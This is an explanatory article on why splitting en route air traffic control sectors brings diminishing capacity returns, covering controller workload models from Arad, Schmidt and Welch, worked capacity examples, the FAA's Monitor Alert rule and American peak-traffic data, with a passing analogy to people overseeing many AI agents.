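# Diminishing capacity returns from splitting air traffic control sectors

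## Sectors, controller teams and how capacity is counted

After a flight climbs away from its departure airport, controllers at an en route centre follow it on a screen and talk to its pilots by radio, to keep aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. No one person could follow every flight a centre handles, so each centre divides its airspace into sectors, with one team of controllers responsible for each sector at any given time. When more aircraft want to cross a sector than its team can handle, traffic managers can hold some of them back, which delays flights and costs airlines money, or they can split the sector in two and add a second team. Each further split usually adds less capacity than the one before it, and below a certain size a sector becomes unworkable. People who oversee many AI agents may run into a similar limit when they divide the agents among more overseers.

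### What a sector team does

A sector has a floor and a ceiling as well as edges on the map, so several can sit one above another. *Sectorisation*, an article in the online aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, lists national borders, restricted areas, and radar and radio coverage among the criteria for drawing the edges. Designers also consider the direction of the main traffic flow, how long aircraft stay in the sector and where their paths cross.

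The team may be one controller or several, but the models of controller workload treat it as one worker. Russo, in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, sorts the team's tasks into five groups: managing flight data, searching for conflicts, coordination, routine radio calls and radar work. EUROCONTROL is the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic across much of Europe. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation between two aircraft, which the team has time to prevent. Coordination is any agreement between neighbouring teams about an aircraft, beyond the routine transfer of control.

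A flight leaving El Paso, Texas, shows how that transfer, the handoff, works. East of the city, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has stacked three sectors. Sector 20 reaches from the ground to 26,000 feet, Sector 63 covers 27,000 to 35,000, and Sector 78 covers 36,000 and up. An airliner heading east to cruise at 37,000 feet starts with the airport's approach controllers, who pass it to Sector 20. The controller there clears it to climb to 26,000 feet, the top of the sector, and offers it to Sector 63 through the computer system. Once Sector 63 accepts, the pilots change radio frequency and call the new team, which clears them to 35,000 feet and offers the flight to Sector 78 in the same way. Vern Payne, who answered questions about FAA practice at a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency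 for aviation, described this routine in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025). He added that automation handles most of the coordination.

A flight that crosses two sectors makes work for both controller teams. Russo's slides follow an Airbus A319 from Athens to Milan through two sectors and list ten events that make work for controllers. Eight of them are the same four tasks done once in each sector: a first call, a check of the flight's data, a search for conflicts and a last call. Only the clearance to descend and the check that the aircraft has reached its new level happen once.

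### Why workload sets the limit

Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007) state in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* that controller workload limits an en route sector's capacity more than separation standards do. Where controllers have radar or similar surveillance, international rules require aircraft to be 5 nautical miles apart horizontally (3 in some airspace) or 1,000 feet apart vertically at most cruising levels.

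By their own figures, an aircraft with 7 nautical miles of lateral spacing and about 0.2 of vertical spacing needs roughly 30 cubic nautical miles to itself. A sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles would then have room for over 300 aircraft, but the busiest American sectors of that size typically hold about 16. This ratio of twenty to one exaggerates the spare room, because real traffic could not fly with every aircraft at the edge of its neighbour's protected zone. But even a tenth of the theoretical number would be twice what the sector handles.

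The controller team's time limits a sector's capacity. The team must handle calls and checks for each aircraft and monitor it until it leaves. The work of handling conflicts grows faster than the number of aircraft, because each new arrival may conflict with any aircraft already there. The team's workload share is the fraction of its time that tasks take up, and the sector reaches capacity when that share reaches a safe limit.

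The separation standard still matters. Over oceans and in other places without radar, spacing can run to 50 or 100 nautical miles, and it can then limit capacity more than controller workload does. Wider spacing also adds to workload, since more pairs of aircraft need attention. The FAA's slides in ICAO's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, from the same 2025 workshop, begin with the point that a smaller standard lets more aircraft fit, then name workload as the key driver in dense or complex airspace. The two points are reasonably consistent if each is applied to the airspace it describes.

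Agencies differ on where the safe limit lies. EUROCONTROL puts a sector at capacity when recorded tasks fill 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes, while the FAA uses 90% of a 15-minute period. When workshop participants asked about the difference, Payne said that American automation relieves controllers of many duties other than separation. That may be part of the reason, but the two percentages also measure different things. EUROCONTROL leaves general monitoring of the screen and recovery time in the uncounted 30%, while the FAA's model counts scanning as a timed task, so a team at 90% by the American count may be no busier than one at 70% by the European count.

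### Occupancy, throughput and transit time

Occupancy is the number of aircraft in a sector at one instant. Throughput is the number that pass through per hour, and transit time is the mean time each one spends inside. When traffic is steady, the three are tied together:

occupancy = throughput × transit time

If one aircraft enters a sector every minute and each stays for 10 minutes, throughput is 60 aircraft an hour and occupancy, the number of aircraft in the sector at once, is ten. At 12:10, for example, the aircraft that entered at 12:00 is just leaving, and the ten that entered from 12:01 to 12:10 are still there. If the sector were half as long, each aircraft would cross it in 5 minutes, and occupancy would fall to five while throughput stayed at 60 an hour. A claim about "capacity" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to throughput or occupancy.

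The FAA's simplest capacity method uses the same relation. Observers timed controllers with stopwatches and arrived at 36 seconds of work per aircraft, or 100 aircraft an hour. Multiplying that rate by an average transit time of 6 minutes gives the sector's capacity as an occupancy of 10 aircraft.

Published capacities are usually hourly figures. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* defines declared capacity as the number of aircraft entering a portion of airspace in a given period, allowing for weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. Payne told the workshop that the FAA does not change this planning figure with the seasons, but lowers a second figure, the operational capacity, when storms, equipment failures or short staffing make the work harder.

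The relation above holds for averages, but real traffic bunches, so an hourly count can hide peaks in occupancy. *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship* (Dalichampt and Plusquellec, 2007) gives an example in which 32 entries in an hour go with occupancies anywhere from 3 to 12. An acceptable hourly total therefore doesn't mean the peak is manageable for the controller team. Occupancy counts catch such peaks, but they require a forecast of how long each flight will stay in the sector, and they still count a level overflight the same as an aircraft descending through other flights' paths. Payne's rule of thumb was that peak occupancy suits large sectors and entry counts suit small ones.

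### What a split takes, and four ways to judge it

A split divides one sector into two, each with its own sector team. Welch and colleagues call it the most common operational way of raising capacity in a manual system. A split normally requires a second radio frequency, a second working position and controllers trained on the new sector. The controller working the whole sector briefs the incoming one on the traffic, moves the aircraft in the new sector's airspace to its frequency and hands them off through the computer. When traffic thins out, one team takes over both sectors and works both frequencies.

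This makes a split easy to reverse during the day, but enough controllers must be on shift. The FAA staffs a shift for the number of sectors that normally open at the peak, with a reserve for breaks and training. Controllers are in short supply. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 5,068 for the en route centres, which had 4,362 fully certified controllers in September 2025, though trainees also work some positions.

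The effect of a split can be measured by the capacity of each new sector, the total capacity of the airspace, the density of aircraft in it, or the number of aircraft handled per team, and these measures do not all change in the same way. SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) gives an example in which a sector with a capacity of 40 aircraft an hour becomes two sectors of 30, for a total of 60. That total is correct only if each aircraft uses just one of the two sectors. If the split runs across the flow, every aircraft passes through both and is counted twice. The table works out both cases, assuming the original sector has a volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles and takes 12 minutes to cross.

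| At capacity | One sector | Two sectors side by side | Two sectors end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput of each sector, per hour | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Throughput of the whole airspace, per hour | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Density, aircraft per 10,000 cubic nautical miles | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Throughput of the whole airspace per team, per hour | 40 | 30 | 15 |

When the two new sectors lie side by side, the split raises total capacity and density by half and cuts each team's output by a quarter. When they lie end to end, with the same two sector capacities, fewer aircraft pass through the airspace than before the split. Real sectors in a row do not necessarily lose a quarter of their throughput when they get shorter, so the last column only illustrates the error of adding their capacities, which counts the same aircraft twice. Occupancies can be added because an aircraft is in only one sector at a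 time.

Density can also mislead. The densest sector that Welch and colleagues found in their American data was the smallest, at 58 cubic nautical miles. Its peak count was one aircraft, a light load for a controller team, but in so small a volume that equals 172 aircraft per 10,000 cubic nautical miles.

The FAA's recent splits at its Jacksonville centre, where traffic in March 2025 was 21% above its pre-pandemic level, show how much the first two measures can differ in practice. Sector 30 used to extend from the ground up with no ceiling and had a peak capacity of 21. (The slides call this a "15-minute peak" without defining it, but American traffic managers usually set such limits as occupancies.) In January 2025 the FAA moved the airspace from 37,000 feet upwards into a new Sector 31. The lower sector now has a capacity of 20 and the upper 21, so on paper the total has nearly doubled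 while each team's capacity has fallen by almost nothing. Splitting by altitude helps because cruising aircraft still take as long to cross the sector as before.

Sector 21, opened the same day above Sector 11, has the same figures, 21 before the split and 20 and 21 after it. Controllers have used it less because the extra traffic it lets through overloads two neighbouring sectors, 33 and 34. The FAA expected to open it consistently only after adding another high sector above those two, which it planned for August or September 2025. Until then, much of Sector 21's capacity did not add to the capacity of the airspace as a whole. The evidence for the successful split is also limited. It comes from the agency that designed the split, covers about a month of use, and shows better-balanced sector loads but includes no figures for delay.

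### Diminishing, zero and negative returns

When managers split a block of airspace repeatedly, the return on each split is the change in the block's total capacity. The invented numbers below give that total, as an occupancy, for one block divided into more and more sectors, each fully staffed.

| Sectors open | Total capacity (aircraft at once) | Change from the last split | Aircraft per team |
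|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 16.0 |
| 2 | 26 | +10 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 32 | +6 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 35 | +3 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 35 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 33 | −2 | 5.5 |

Returns diminish when each added sector raises total capacity by less than the one before, as the third and fourth do here. The fifth brings a zero return because it requires another team but adds no capacity. With the sixth, total capacity falls, so the return is negative. That can happen if the teams spend so much time on handoffs and coordination that the work of the added team no longer makes up for it.

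Aircraft per team falls from the first split onwards, even while total capacity is still rising, so a fall in that column does not indicate negative returns. Diminishing returns alone are not a reason to stop splitting either. A fourth team that adds room for three aircraft may be well worth staffing on a summer afternoon when flights would otherwise be held on the ground, but not on a quiet morning.

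These returns are hard to measure from traffic records, because a sector that never holds more than nine aircraft may have reached its limit or may never have had demand for more. Welch and colleagues found that many of the peak counts they measured were below capacity because demand was too low.

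## A workload equation for split sectors

Because traffic records are a poor guide to a sector's limit, researchers estimate how much capacity a split adds by modeling the sector team's workload. The model adds up the time the team spends on each task, based on how often the task occurs and how long it takes. American researchers have built such models since the early 1960s. The most complete one described here, from 2015, covers a single sector, but some algebra extends it to an airspace that managers divide repeatedly.

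### Arad's control load

Bar-Atid Arad developed the theory at the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration) while on sabbatical from Israel's Department of Civil Aviation. *Control Load, Control Capacity and Optimal Sector Design* (Arad, Golden and colleagues, 1963) divided the load on a sector team into parts. Background load, such as administration, doesn't depend on the number of aircraft in the sector. Routine load comes from handling each aircraft individually, through its radio calls, paperwork and handoffs in and out. Airspace load comes from keeping aircraft apart.

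They calculated the routine load as

routine load = k1 × N / T

where N is the number of aircraft in the sector, T is the average time each one stays, in hours, and k1 is the work that an average aircraft makes. Since N/T is the throughput, the formula multiplies aircraft per hour by work per aircraft. The unit of work is the effort of taking one airliner straight and level through the sector. Other traffic gets other weights. In the 1963 example a non-airline aircraft counts as 1.1 airliners, a climb or descent adds 0.2, and a handoff to or from an airport's approach controllers adds 0.3.

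The airspace load has a different form:

airspace load = k2 × 2aVN² / (gS)

Here a is the separation minimum in nautical miles, V is the average speed in knots, and S is the area of the sector in square nautical miles. The factor g accounts for how traffic is spread across directions and altitudes, and k2 is the work per conflict. Later writers have sometimes dropped k2. For example, Mogford (1995), a review of research on air traffic complexity for the FAA, gives 2aVN²/gS as the airspace load. In the original report, that expression is the expected number of conflicts per hour, which must be multiplied by k2 to give a load. The difference matters because a better radar display can reduce the work per conflict without changing the number of conflicts.

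The 1963 report applies both formulas to a sector of 2,600 square nautical miles between about 5,000 and 18,000 feet. Aircraft fly through it at an average of 188 knots and stay 21 minutes, and controllers keep them 5 miles apart. With assumed values for the work coefficients, the load above the background comes to

load = 4N + 0.26N²

Eight aircraft then create a routine load of 32 and an airspace load of 17, for a total of 49. With sixteen aircraft, the routine load doubles to 64 and the airspace load quadruples to 67, so doubling the traffic multiplies the total load by 2.7. Arad and colleagues also supposed that a display showing each aircraft's identity and altitude would reduce the load to 2.9N + 0.17N². Between ten and eleven aircraft would then create the same load that eight did without the display.

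They wanted fewer and larger sectors. The continental United States had more than 380 en route sectors, and over half of the system's recurring cost rose in proportion to their number. They argued that conflicts arise from where people want to fly, so the expected number in a block of airspace doesn't depend on how the agency divides it. But routine load exists only because sectors are limited in size. They therefore rated a sector by the proportion of its load, excluding background load, that comes from conflicts. When aircraft fly in random directions, that proportion rises with the average length of an aircraft's track through the sector.

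The resulting rule is that sectors should be as large as the team's capacity allows and give aircraft long tracks, so no single size in square miles is best. Fixed routes complicate this. For example, if two streams of ten aircraft an hour merge into one and the design load is 50 units, the best sector includes 13 miles of each incoming route and 27 miles of the outgoing one. Arad and colleagues did not think a short peak justified smaller sectors. In their example of a busy day, they preferred to add a third controller from 5:30 to 7:30 in the evening and leave the boundaries unchanged.

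To estimate k1, they showed controllers pairs of printed radar pictures, covering twenty traffic situations in all, and had them judge the work in each. The formula as a whole did poorly in later tests. Mogford reports that in 1965 Jolitz found it predicted controllers' own judgments of load in 16 sectors less accurately than a measure equivalent to aircraft handled per hour. In 1978 Hurst and Rose found no relationship between modified versions of Arad's load factors and ratings of how hard controllers in New York and Boston were working, while peak traffic counts had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. These results are a reason to distrust the early weights, but they are weaker evidence against the N² term, which only becomes large when a sector is close to full.

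### Schmidt's timed tasks

D. K. Schmidt's control difficulty index of 1976 based its weights on measured times instead of judgment. As Mogford describes it, the index multiplies the expected hourly number of each type of event by a weight based on how long the team needs to deal with one, then adds up the results. The weights came from field surveys, interviews, video recordings and direct timing. The most demanding event was preventing two aircraft on crossing routes from coming too close, followed by preventing one aircraft from overtaking another, and then the handoff.

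In a second paper, in 1978, Schmidt treated the controller as the server in a queue of tasks. This let him express load as the fraction of time that tasks take up, which is the workload share. His simulations gave about 55 seconds of work per conflict, plus 28 seconds per aircraft in high sectors and 46 seconds per aircraft in low sectors with many arrivals. Controllers reported that a sector had reached its maximum when tasks filled 80% of the available time.

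Queueing theory helps explain why the limit lies below 100%. In the simplest textbook queue, where tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is four times the average task length when the server is busy 80% of the time. At 90% the wait is nine times that length, and at 95% it is nineteen times. A controller who is busy 95% of the time would get through the work, but would often get to a conflict late. The 80% limit comes from controllers' reports in the simulations, not from this formula.

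The FAA's technical centre used Schmidt's model to forecast how many staff and consoles traffic growth would require. Welch and colleagues found that Schmidt had no general way to calculate how often conflicts would occur in a sector, and that he did not separate recurring work (monitoring, vectoring and spacing, which continue while an aircraft is in the sector) from the work of letting an aircraft in and out. The model therefore tends to overestimate the capacity of large sectors and underestimate that of small ones. The FAA's later model, which the Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* describes, also adds up task times. It uses nine tasks of the radar controller and assumes that every aircraft in the sector needs some monitoring.

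### Welch's equations

Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, filled both gaps. He set out to improve on Monitor Alert, the FAA's system for warning of overloaded sectors, which works out capacity from transit time alone. Each of his three equations gives the share of a sector team's time that one type of work takes up:

handoff work = N × τt / T

conflict work = N(N + 1) × B / Q

recurring work = N × R

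The capacity of the sector, as an occupancy, is the value of N at which the three shares add up to 0.8.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Aircraft in the sector at one instant | Solved for |
| T | Mean transit time | 872 seconds in the average American sector |
| τt | Team's time for one aircraft's handoffs, in and out | 3.2 seconds |
| Q | Volume of the sector | Differs by sector |
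| Mh, Mv | Horizontal and vertical distances within which two aircraft are in conflict | 7 nautical miles, 1,000 feet |
| dc | Separation lost while the team resolves a conflict | 1.9 nautical miles |
| B | 2 × dc × Mh × Mv | 4.38 cubic nautical miles |
| R | Share of the team's time taken by one aircraft's recurring work | 17 seconds in every 600, or 0.028 |

The quantity dc is a distance, the product of the speed at which two aircraft in conflict approach each other and the time that the team spends on the conflict. Welch could not measure the two separately. If the aircraft close faster or the team works more slowly, dc rises and so does conflict work.

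Welch took the limit of 0.8 from Schmidt. He set background work at zero because peaks last only a few minutes and the team can postpone such work until they pass. He estimated τt, dc and R by fitting the model to peak traffic counts from 2007. In the same fit, recurring work rose by 44%, with R increasing from 0.028 to 0.041, when every aircraft in the sector changed altitude by more than 2,000 feet.

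For a given number of aircraft, a longer sector has fewer handoffs per hour because each aircraft stays longer, and a sector of greater volume has fewer conflicts because the aircraft are further apart. Recurring work does not depend on sector size. Welch used these relationships to calculate the capacity of a very long tube-shaped sector, where handoffs and conflicts almost disappear. If all the aircraft are cruising, the sector holds 0.8 / 0.0283, or about 28 aircraft.

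### Why conflicts grow with the square of traffic

A conflict involves two aircraft, so the number of conflicts depends on the number of pairs. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, more than four times as many. In general, N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2 when N is large.

An imaginary box around an aircraft reaches 7 miles to either side and 1,000 feet above and below. As the aircraft moves relative to another, the box sweeps out a tunnel 14 miles wide and 2,000 feet high, and the two conflict if the other aircraft is inside it. The tunnel's volume after an hour is its cross-section multiplied by the closing speed. The tunnel fills a smaller share of a larger sector, so a given pair's chance of conflict is inversely proportional to the sector's volume, Q. Multiplying the number of pairs by the tunnel's volume and dividing by Q gives the number of conflicts per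 hour, and multiplying that by the time each conflict takes gives Welch's conflict work. Arad's formula has the same form in two dimensions, with a strip in place of the tunnel and the sector's area in place of its volume.

Welch's equation uses N(N + 1) instead of the N² this reasoning gives, because the number of aircraft in a sector fluctuates. A sector that averages ten aircraft sometimes holds seven and sometimes thirteen, and the extra conflicts at thirteen outnumber those saved at seven. If aircraft arrive at random, the squared count averages 110, or 10 × 11, instead of 100. This correction slightly overstates the conflict work, because the number of pairs among n aircraft is proportional to n(n − 1), which averages N² under the same assumption. The overstatement is about a tenth of the conflict work in a sector with nine aircraft and less in fuller ones.

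### Three growth laws

The growth laws below are derived from Welch's equations for a single sector. He did not publish a formula for splitting sectors, but he devoted one appendix to airspace with several sectors, where he noted that the most constrained sector along a route limits the flow on the whole route.

Suppose that a block of airspace holds K aircraft and that managers divide it evenly among n sector teams. Each team has K/n aircraft in a volume of Q/n. If every cut lies across the flow, so that each flight passes through all the sectors in turn, its transit time in each sector is T/n. Putting these quantities into Welch's equations gives the workload share of each team:

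K × τt/T + K(K/n + 1) × B/Q + (K/n) × R = 0.8

The first term, handoff work, does not contain n, because shortening a sector does not change how many flights pass through it per hour.

We can see how each type of work affects the return on a split by supposing it is the only type. Together, n teams have n times as much time as one team, and we need to find how much of the added time the added aircraft use up.

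If only recurring work counted, K would be 0.8n/R, or about 28 aircraft per team. Each aircraft creates the same amount of recurring work wherever it is, so doubling the number of teams would double capacity, with no diminishing returns.

If conflicts were the only source of workload, K would grow as the square root of n, ignoring a small correction for fluctuating traffic. The total number of conflicts in the airspace depends on K²/Q, and boundaries inside the airspace do not change it, as Arad and colleagues had argued. Twice as many teams can resolve twice as many conflicts, but 41% more aircraft would cause that many, so doubling the traffic would take four times as many teams. Returns diminish even if the teams never communicate, because the added aircraft conflict with those already there as well as with one another.

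If only handoffs counted, K would be 0.8T/τt for any number of teams, because each new boundary adds a handoff for every flight, and those handoffs use up all the time the new team adds. Monitor Alert's basic rule has the same effect, since a sector half as long has half the capacity and the two halves together have the same capacity as the whole sector. If the sectors were side by side instead, no flight would gain a handoff, and K would grow in proportion to n.

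| What takes up the team's time | 1 team | 2 teams | 4 teams | 8 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring work only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Conflicts only | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Handoffs only, cuts across the flow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are total occupancy, with one team's capacity set at 1. Real teams do all three types of work, so the return on a split depends on the mix, which changes as the sectors get smaller.

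The derivation assumes that traffic spreads evenly through the airspace, that every sector gets an equal part of it, and that each task takes as long in a small sector as in a large one. It also assumes that a boundary adds no work except the handoff. Uneven traffic would lower the totals, because one sector reaches its limit while others still have room.

### A worked example

In this example, aircraft cross an airspace of 10,000 cubic nautical miles in 872 seconds, the mean transit time in Welch's data. At 450 knots, they travel 109 nautical miles in that time. All the aircraft are cruising, and τt, dc and R have the values in the table of symbols.

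With one sector, each aircraft's handoffs take 3.2/872 of the team's time, or 0.0037, and its recurring work takes 0.0283. B/Q is 0.00044. The equation is then

0.0037N + 0.00044N(N + 1) + 0.0283N = 0.8

and its solution is N = 19.5. For two, four and eight sectors the same calculation uses a half, a quarter and an eighth of the volume and of the transit time.

| Sectors | Aircraft per team | Total occupancy | Gain per added team | Handoff work | Conflict work | Recurring work |
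|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 19.5 | – | 7% | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 15.9 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 4 | 12.1 | 48.5 | 8.4 | 18% | 28% | 34% |
| 8 | 8.7 | 69.8 | 5.3 | 26% | 30% | 25% |

The last three columns give each team's workload shares at capacity, which add up to 80% apart from rounding. Eight teams handle 3.6 times as many aircraft as one team. The first split adds 12 aircraft, while the four teams added in the last step add about 5 each. Solving the equation for n gives 2.8 teams to double the single sector's occupancy and about ten to quadruple it.

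Splitting brings diminishing returns because the mix of work changes. In the undivided sector, recurring work takes up more than two-thirds of the team's task time, and it divides perfectly among teams. As the sectors shrink, handoffs and conflicts, which extra teams relieve least, take up a growing share of that time. If every aircraft were climbing or descending, recurring work would be heavier, and the single sector would hold only 15.5 aircraft. Splitting would then increase capacity by a larger factor, with eight teams handling 4.1 times as many aircraft as one.

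The lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic. Because each flight still needs 872 seconds to cross the whole airspace, throughput rises in proportion to total occupancy, from 81 aircraft an hour with one sector to 288 with eight. Each of the eight teams would receive a new aircraft every 12.5 seconds in a sector less than 14 miles long. They would have to exchange calls with each aircraft on arrival and departure. A handoff time of 3.2 seconds is barely long enough for those calls, and it is far below Schmidt's 28 to 46 seconds, although his figures include some recurring work.

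The values Welch and colleagues used in 2007 include 15 seconds per aircraft for entry and exit, heavier conflict work and much lighter recurring work. For the same airspace, they give total occupancies of 15.1, 19.6, 24.3 and 28.6 for one, two, four and eight sectors, so eight teams handle less than twice as many aircraft as one. Both sets of values come from comparing the same type of model with American peak traffic. They give similar capacities for the undivided sector but very different gains from splitting it.

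### Why the model never gives negative returns

In this model, adding another team always increases capacity at least slightly. For any fixed number of aircraft in the airspace, a further split leaves each team's handoff work unchanged and reduces both its conflict work and its recurring work. This frees some of every team's time, so the airspace can take more aircraft. The gains shrink with each split, and with the 2015 values the total approaches but never exceeds about 195 aircraft, because by then handoffs would fill nearly all of every team's time.

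Real splits can do worse, since they add work that the equations omit. Hopkin, whom Mogford cites, wrote in 1982 that creating smaller sectors becomes self-defeating when the added coordination outweighs the reduction in other work. In the model, with 48.5 aircraft in the airspace, going from four sectors to eight reduces each team's workload share from 80% to 50%. Returns turn negative only if the split also adds work that fills more than 30% of each team's time, or 18 minutes per hour. With the 2007 values, the same split frees only 12%, about 7 minutes per hour, so much less coordination would cancel the gain.

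Some omitted work lowers total capacity, but capacity still rises with each added team. If every team spent a tenth of its time on background work, each new team would still add the rest of its time. Further splitting can reduce total capacity only if the work per team grows with the number of sectors.

Coordination may do that. Arad and colleagues identified "induced loads" that one sector imposes on its neighbour. In their examples, a team has to call again when its neighbour is too busy to answer promptly, and a team with radar has to space aircraft more widely before handing them to a sector without it. Arad and colleagues left these loads out of their formula on the assumption that they would not generally affect sector design, but more boundaries create more occasions for them. Conflicts near a boundary can also occupy two teams, and a team may not have enough time to deal with an aircraft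 before it leaves a very short sector.

An invented case shows how longer handoffs could reverse the result. Suppose that the time spent on each aircraft's handoffs, including coordination, is proportional to the number of sectors, rising from 3.2 seconds with one to 25.6 seconds with eight, and that everything else in the worked example stays the same. Total occupancy is then 19.5 with one sector, 28.4 with two and 31.2 with four, but falls to 23.1 with eight. Even the longest handoff time here is shorter than the 28 seconds that Schmidt measured in high sectors. Returns can therefore turn negative without unusually long handoffs, if handoff time keeps rising with each split.

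## Peak traffic and sector size in American data

The task times in the workload equations come from records of real traffic. In 2007, and again in 2015 with much more data, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated the task times that best fit the busiest moments in hundreds of American sectors. Both times they found that the number of aircraft a sector can hold at once grows more slowly than its volume, so two small sectors can together hold more aircraft than the large one they replace.

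### Sectors in the north-east

For the 2007 study, Welch and colleagues used the 455 en route sectors within range of the Corridor Integrated Weather System, a weather service for air traffic managers that covered the northeastern United States and the Toronto area. They chose three weekdays with clear skies, because storms lower capacity. For each sector, they averaged the number of aircraft over every five-minute period and kept the highest average. Most of these peaks were between 6 and 14 aircraft, and the mean was 9.

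They then used each sector's length, height and volume to calculate how many aircraft it should be able to hold. Shape mattered as well as size. Sector 32 of the Washington centre and Sector 45 of the Atlanta centre both have a volume of a little over 10,000 cubic nautical miles, but the Washington sector is about 170 nautical miles long and the Atlanta sector about 80. Because aircraft stay longer in the Washington sector, its calculated capacity is 16.3 aircraft, compared with 12.9 for the Atlanta sector.

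Among sectors of the same shape and height, capacity rises roughly as the square root of volume, so a sector four times as big holds about twice as many aircraft. Density therefore falls as sectors grow. All the region's high-altitude airspace held 749 aircraft at its busiest instant, or fewer than 4 per 10,000 cubic nautical miles, compared with 172 in the smallest sector when it held its one aircraft. A small sector needs about as many controllers as a large one when both are at their limit, so each of its controllers handles fewer aircraft.

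Peak traffic should never exceed a correctly calculated capacity, but it did in ten sectors, in eight of them by two aircraft or fewer. The largest excess was in a sector around Toronto's main airport, which peaked at 18 aircraft, 8 above its calculated capacity. The sector runs from the ground to 24,000 feet, and its traffic climbs, descends and flies slowly, so aircraft stay in it much longer than assumed. Welch and colleagues tripled its transit time in the model and lowered the closing speed between aircraft from 440 to 300 knots. Only two sectors then exceeded their calculated capacity, by two aircraft at most.

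They made these changes after seeing the misfit, and a lower closing speed raises the calculated capacity of every sector. The test was also easy to pass because most sectors peaked far below their calculated limits, and doubling the limits would have left even fewer sectors above them.

### The Monitor Alert rule

The FAA's Monitor Alert system compares the forecast number of aircraft in each sector with a set value, which is the agency's estimate of how many the sector can hold. It warns traffic managers when the forecast comes close to that value, which is a prompt for a closer look rather than a hard limit. According to *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter* (Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, 2016), managers usually respond by accepting the heavy load for a short time, splitting the sector or assigning another controller to it. If that isn't enough, they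 slow or reroute flights.

For more than twenty years the values came from a table in the FAA's manual *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014). Each value in the table depends only on the average time that aircraft spent in the sector between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on five consecutive weekdays.

| Mean transit time (minutes) | Alert value (aircraft at once) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 |
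| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 |
| 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 11 | 18 |
| 12 or more | 18 |

For transit times up to 11 minutes, each value is the transit time divided by the 36 seconds of work that the FAA allowed for each aircraft, rounded to a whole number. Facilities could raise or lower the value by three aircraft, or by more if traffic managers and the controllers' representatives agreed. In slides that ICAO published in 2025, the FAA derives both the 36 seconds and the ceiling of 18 from the assumption that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes and 18 in any one minute.

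The rule uses only the time aircraft take to cross a sector, so a narrow sector gets the same value as a wide one of the same length. For example, cruising aircraft at 450 knots cross a sector 60 nautical miles long in 8 minutes, and the table gives 13 aircraft whether the sector is 10 or 100 miles wide. If both sectors are 10,000 feet deep, Welch's equations, with the values he fitted in 2015, give about 10 for the narrow one and 18 for the wide one. Aircraft in the narrow sector are so close together that conflicts take up more than half of the team's task time, and the rule ignores conflicts.

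The values in use were even less sensitive to size. Welch and colleagues found in 2007 that the most common values in the region they studied were 15 and 16, in sectors of every volume. Sixteen aircraft in 1,000 cubic nautical miles would be more than ten times the density of an average sector there. Such high values did little practical harm because small sectors never came near those counts, but they were useless as a guide to what a small sector could handle.

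Some centres corrected the rule's values by hand. Hanson and colleagues compared calculated with published values at the Miami centre, using 779,095 flights through 42 sectors in five months of 2015. The rule gave 18 for Sector 3, where the centre had published 10, and about 10.6 for Sector 46, where it had published 15. The middle 70% of transit times ranged from 3 to 27 minutes in Sector 3, but only from 4 to 9 minutes in Sector 46. Hanson and colleagues suspected that such variation marks traffic that is harder to control, though they did not have the centre's reasons for its changes. A sector's calculated value also varied by 1.9 aircraft on average across seven similar weeks in one autumn.

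Traffic managers also reported that no guidance existed for setting values when a sector was split or combined. The 2014 manual allowed the value for combined sectors to exceed the baseline by more than three but gave no method for calculating it. Managers had to rely on experience to estimate how much capacity a split would add.

The table no longer applies. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced it from November of that year with a model of controller workload that the agency had developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The notice explains that the FAA replaced the old method, which dated from 1995, because it ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors, did not allow for changes over time, and covered only single sectors, not the combinations that centres often use. In the manual as changed in January 2026, the FAA's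 *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* states only that baseline values come from a workload-based model and that facilities may adjust them. The 36-second method still appears in teaching material such as ICAO's *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity*.

The 2025 slides describe how analysts calculate the new alert values. They sort a sector's traffic by whether it is cruising, climbing and descending, or delayed, and by whether keeping the aircraft apart takes little or much work. They set an alert value for each type from the highest traffic count observed, then average these values, weighted by how often each type occurs. In the slides' example, values between 17 and 22 give a single value of 20. Local experts can then adjust the result and add values for common sector combinations. The new method allows for differences in complexity, but it still relies partly on observed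 peaks, so it shares some of the problems of the Lincoln Laboratory data.

### Fitting a ceiling to 9,170 sector-days

Welch's 2015 study covered each of the 20 centres in the continental United States on its ten busiest days of 2007, the busiest year on record at the time. He recorded each sector's highest instantaneous aircraft count on each day, which gave 9,170 sector-days. The median peak was 13 aircraft, and about 96% of the peaks were below 20.

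When he plotted these peaks against transit time, the points filled the area under a fairly clear upper edge, which he called the frontier. The frontier rises with transit time, but less than proportionally, because aircraft that stay longer still need monitoring and can still conflict with one another. It rises similarly with sector volume, and it falls as a larger share of the aircraft climb or descend. Only about a tenth of the sector-days lie near the frontier. Most of the others had too little traffic to reach it.

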